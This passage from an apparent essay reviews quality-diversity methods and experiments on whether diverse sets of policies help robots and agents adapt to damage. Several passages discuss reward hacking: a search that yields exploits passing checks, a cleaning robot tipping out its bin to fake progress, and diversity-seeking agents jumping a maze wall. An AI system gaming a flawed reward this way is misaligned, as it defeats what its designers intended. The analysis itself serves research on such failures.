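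If every member fails, the sensible fallback is an option the user already trusts, such as the existing policy or the current power-station plan. The failed members are still useful because they show what to change. If they all fail for the same reason, the reward or the descriptor needs correcting. If they fail for different reasons, the quality floor may have excluded the sound solutions, and the user could try a wider margin. When checks take little effort, the user can also repeat them on a few members, since a sound solution fails a check one time in ten.

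Generating new candidates until one passes is risky, because the check then becomes part of what the search optimises. If a search produces only exploits and each has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten passes. The user can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts in advance and keeping a second, different check for the candidate that passes.

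## Whether diverse sets hold up when conditions change

A damaged robot can test the behaviours in a diverse archive without human help. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot an archive of gaits and then damaged its legs. The robot usually found a working gait in about a minute.

### A robot that loses a leg

Each gait has 36 parameters, including how far and when each joint swings. MAP-Elites built the archive in a simulation of the undamaged robot, scoring each gait by the distance walked in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time each of the six legs touched the ground, divided into five levels per leg, which gives 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated gaits and two weeks on a 16-core computer, the archive held about 13,000 gaits.

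The simulated speeds are the robot's initial expectations. When its real speed drops, it tries the most promising gait, measures how fast it actually walks, and revises its expectations for similar gaits. The predicted speed of a gait $x$ is then

$$\hat v(x) = v_{\text{sim}}(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\big(\mathbf{v}_{\text{real}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{sim}}\big),$$

where the last bracket lists the prediction errors in the trials so far, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ measures how similar the gait's descriptor is to those of the tested gaits, and $\mathbf{K}$ measures how similar the tested gaits are to one another. After a single trial, the correction is almost exactly the error multiplied by the similarity. Suppose a gait should reach 0.40 metres per second but manages only 0.10 because it relies on a missing leg. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 then loses 0.15 from its prediction, while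 a very different gait keeps its own. One failure therefore counts against a whole family of gaits. The robot stops once a measured speed is at least 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the method on a legged robot in each of six conditions: intact, one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, two legs missing, and a makeshift repair. For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight tests. The robot then walked at median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. With the same damage, a standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second, compared with 0.24 on the intact robot.

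Another test used a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. In 12 of 14 damage conditions, such as a stuck joint, the gripper came within five centimetres of the bin's centre in every run.

### Attempts, diversity and selection

A robot with an archive of gaits may recover because it gets several attempts, because the gaits differ, or because it has a good rule for choosing which gait to try next. Testing whether diversity itself helps requires a control archive of equally good but similar gaits, used with the same number of attempts and the same selection rule.

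Cully and colleagues tested versions of their method with parts removed, using simulations of a robot with one leg missing. The table shows the median of the best speeds found, in metres per second.

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Guided search of the archive, ignoring simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
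| Guided search without an archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The picking rule adds 0.05 after 17 trials. Extra attempts can replace it, since 150 random picks do as well as 17 guided ones. The archive makes a much larger difference, but that difference reflects both the diversity and the quality of its gaits. Every gait in the archive came from a search through 40 million candidates, while the search without an archive started from nothing. An archive of fast but similar gaits would have separated the two effects, but Cully and colleagues did not test one. I expect diversity matters a great deal here, because similar gaits probably depend on the same leg, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

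The choice of descriptor hardly affected walking speed. Six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave a speed of 0.23 after 17 trials, compared with 0.24 when the descriptor was the time each leg spends on the ground. In Nilsen's gridworlds, by contrast, the descriptor often determined whether any intended solution survived. Many descriptors will probably produce some gaits that rely less on a particular leg, but few separate intended behaviour from tampering.

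### Eight methods on the same tests

When Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL under disturbances, they compared it only with other reinforcement-learning methods. Chalumeau and colleagues compared four reinforcement-learning methods with four evolutionary ones. Two of the reinforcement-learning methods use SMERL's gate, and two add a diversity bonus to the reward without the gate. The bonus comes from either DIAYN or DADS, which rewards a policy for having effects that can be predicted from its code. The evolutionary methods are MAP-Elites, AURORA, and a PGA version of each, which also uses a critic to improve policies.

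There were seven simulated tasks. A point and a four-legged "ant" each had to get through a maze, and the ant also had to run around a trap and, in a separate task, move in any direction using little energy. In the other three tasks, the ant, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah had to run forwards. Each method had two hours on one graphics processor per task, with five runs. The table gives the number of simulated steps averaged over all tasks, and the median results for the ant's forward-running task.

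| Method | Steps (millions) | Best score | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL with DIAYN | 10 | 1,710 | 62,000 |
| SMERL with DADS | 8.5 | 1,610 | 83,000 |
| Reward plus DIAYN | 10 | 1,340 | 129,000 |
| Reward plus DADS | 8.5 | 1,240 | 288,000 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,600 | 425 | 908,000 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 180 | 1,450 | 919,000 |
| AURORA | 1,200 | 505 | 582,000 |
| PGA-AURORA | 110 | 1,440 | 733,000 |

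No method was best on every task and measure. Reinforcement learning found the best single policy on four of the seven tasks, with a different method each time. An evolutionary method had the highest QD score on every task, but MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites had an advantage because they searched with the same descriptors Chalumeau and colleagues used for scoring. MAP-Elites also took 160 times as many steps as SMERL with DIAYN, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

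To test adaptation, Chalumeau and colleagues changed gravity or the strength of one leg's motors in the running tasks, and moved the target in the ant's maze. Without retraining, they tested each policy 100 times in the new conditions and kept the one with the best median score. When gravity or motor strength changed by less than half, the PGA methods did about as well as reinforcement learning, and plain MAP-Elites and AURORA did worse. An evolutionary method was best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its score, while the reinforcement-learning methods lost at least 60%.

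However, percentage losses can make weak policies look better than they are. Plain MAP-Elites lost at most 20% on the running ant across all the gravity settings, but its best score was only 425 to begin with. A policy that starts at 1,710 and loses 70% still scores 513.

SMERL's gate was more useful under small changes than large ones. On the ant, SMERL with DIAYN was clearly better than the added bonus when motor strength changed by less than 25%. Beyond about 60%, the added bonus did as well or better. This fits SMERL's robustness theorem, which covers only new conditions whose best policy was already near-optimal in training. A low quality floor, or none, is therefore the better choice for a user who expects severe damage.

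In a final test, the half-cheetah had to jump hurdles. A separate controller learned to choose one of the stored policies every ten steps. The controller consistently cleared several hurdles in a row with policies from PGA-MAP-Elites or from reward plus DIAYN, but failed with policies from the other six methods. The two successful methods had little else in common, so a high QD score doesn't guarantee that the policies will be useful to a controller that switches between them.

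These tests don't isolate the effect of diversity either. The reinforcement-learning methods learned five policies each, while an archive had room for 1,024, so the evolutionary methods seem to have had far more attempts at adapting. Drawing only five policies from each archive would have made the comparison fairer. The tests also didn't include five good policies trained without any diversity reward, as Kumar and colleagues did for SMERL.

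### A team of chess players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, ran a control for diversity. They modified AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, so that one network contains ten players. Player 0 trains only to win. The others also earn DOMiNO's bonus for keeping a target distance from their nearest teammate. The distance between two players is measured by where their pieces usually stand. The ten players together played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

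They tested the players on puzzles that mislead chess programs. Every player searches the position, and a rule then picks one player's move without seeing the solution. The main rule takes the players whose estimates of the position are close to the highest and picks the one with the lowest estimate, which gives some protection against overestimates. With the largest search budget, the team solved about 9% more puzzles than player 0 on one of five puzzle sets, and between 0.6% fewer and 1.7% more on the others. The team's score was higher on all five sets when a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it, so the rule often missed a correct answer that a player had found.

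The control compared the team with repeated searches by player 0, using a smaller version of the system on one puzzle set. The diverse team solved more puzzles than the same number of repeated searches at every team size and search budget, with both the oracle and a practical picking rule. Because the number of searches was equal and player 0 was usually the strongest player, neither extra attempts nor better individual players can explain the result. This comparison is the clearest evidence among these studies that diversity itself helps.

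Independently trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero are a stricter control, because chance variation in training makes them differ from one another. Three such copies together also solved more puzzles than one. Three diverse teams solved considerably more than the three copies, but they apparently offered 15 players to choose from instead of three.

In matches against AlphaZero, player 0 alone was 30 points stronger on the Elo scale, which rates chess strength, so part of the benefit came from training alongside varied teammates. Picking a player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, which corresponds to scoring about 57%. A perfect choice would have raised it to 60. But the picking rule used the results of 499 other games that each player had played from the same opening against the same opponent, and a team facing a new opponent would have no such record.

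### An agent that changes its prompt when stuck

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, built an archive of prompts, each of which gives a language model a different planning style. The model plans the actions of a simulated household robot, which has 2,000 steps to find objects and carry them to a destination. MAP-Elites sorts the prompts by how much of the robot's activity goes into gathering information and how consistently its actions advance the task.

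If the robot makes no progress for ten steps, the system returns it to its last checkpoint and switches to the untried prompt whose descriptor is farthest from the current one. With GPT-4 as the planner, the success rate was 0.31 without switching, 0.41 when the system switched without considering how the prompts differ, and 0.47 with the full rule. Retrying with another prompt added 0.10, and picking a distant prompt added another 0.06.

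The 0.06 suggests that differences between prompts matter, but every version used the same diverse archive. To isolate the effect of diversity, Xu and colleagues would have had to switch among equally good prompts with similar styles, or restart the same prompt from the checkpoint, but they report neither test. Some of the gain may also come from returning to the checkpoint, which a physical robot can't do after dropping a plate.

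They also added an archive to an existing system that follows spoken-style directions through buildings. Success rose from 35.2% to 37.3% over 1,839 attempts, or about 39 more successes. The gain is modest, but it shows that the approach can work outside the transport task.

### When no stored solution works

An archive can't help if the new conditions require something it doesn't contain. In the two robot-arm conditions where some runs failed, the success rates were 60% and 80%. Cully and colleagues found that the postures that worked after the damage were not in the archive. The descriptor was the gripper's final position, so the archive kept only one posture for each position. After a joint breaks, a discarded posture might be the only one that can still reach that position.

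With a missing leg, the six-legged robot could still use its archive to find fast gaits on slopes of up to 10 degrees, but it did worse and needed more trials on steeper ones. Cully and colleagues blame the simple controller, which can't keep the legs vertical on a slope. If they are right, a larger archive made with the same controller wouldn't solve the problem.

Choosing from a finished archive is also different from continuing to learn. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) found that MAP-Elites did well in a maze with misleading rewards but was at a disadvantage in a modified maze, where a robot had to build on what it had already learned by passing a series of points in order. This is a reason not to expect MAP-Elites to be good at every kind of adaptation, though it doesn't contradict the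 damaged-robot results, which involved choosing from stored gaits.

### Training one policy on varied conditions

If the designer can predict the new conditions, it may be better to train for them. Zahavy and colleagues trained a single AlphaZero on the starting positions of their puzzles, without showing it the solutions. Its success rate rose from 12% to 76% on one set of hard puzzles and from 4% to 96% on another. On the same two sets, picking from the diverse team solved only 2–3% more puzzles than player 0 did alone.

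Practice also carried over to similar puzzles. When AlphaZero practised on part of the second set, it solved 88% of the rest. But when it practised on a single position, it solved a different one only 12% of the time. A diverse team makes more sense when nobody knows which positions will come up.

Training on many tasks can also prepare one policy for tasks it has never seen. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents to combine objects in the right order in a grid world. Agents that had trained on more varied maps, objects or recipes began new tasks at nearly their old success rate. In a simpler world where the agent moves objects by bumping into them, increasing the number of training tasks from one to 1,000 reduced the initial drop in success on new tasks from about 95 percentage points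 to about 50. But over a sequence of ten sets of tasks, the agents with the most varied training levelled off at lower success rates on new tasks.

Seth and colleagues did not compare their agents with an archive, so their results don't show which approach is better. A deliberately diverse set may not be necessary. In Feiden and colleagues' cart-and-pole experiment, 48 ordinary policies adapted about as well as the best archive. Training a few ordinary policies from different random starts, and one policy on varied conditions, is therefore worth doing before building an archive.

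### Why a broken leg differs from a wrong reward

In most of these experiments, as in the tests of SMERL, the score used to choose a solution was still correct. If the reward is wrong, choosing by the same trials can make the results worse.

Trying more members of a set makes a robot more likely to find one that works after damage, but also more likely to select one that exploits a flawed reward. If each member independently has a 10% chance of working after some damage, trying ten gives a 65% chance of finding one that works, compared with 10% for trying one. If the robot is undamaged but each member independently has a 10% chance of being an exploit that outscores every legitimate solution, trying ten gives the same 65% chance of finding an exploit, which the robot will then choose because it scores highest.

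Switching after a failure has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues' system changes the prompt only when progress stops. If a cleaning robot measured its progress by the dirt count, tipping out its bin would look like steady progress, so the system would never switch.

In two of the experiments, the score changed after training, which is closer to having a wrong reward. Postures with similar joint angles scored higher when the arm's archive was built, but after the arm was damaged, postures were scored on distance to the bin. Chalumeau and colleagues moved the target in the ant's maze, and policies trained for the old target could often reach the new one. An archive built for one score can therefore be useful for another. But in both cases the descriptor included the final position, which the new score depended on, and the researchers supplied a correct new score. A user who hasn't noticed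 a flaw in the reward has neither advantage. Language models' success on problems in new subjects is also weak evidence about wrong rewards, because those tests have known answers.

In the original ant maze, where the score was not corrected, Chalumeau and colleagues found that all the reinforcement-learning methods that seek diversity learned to jump over a wall and go straight to the target, while ordinary reinforcement learning did not. The jump is a clever solution if the goal is only to reach the target, but it is an exploit if the designer wanted a robot that could find its way through a maze.
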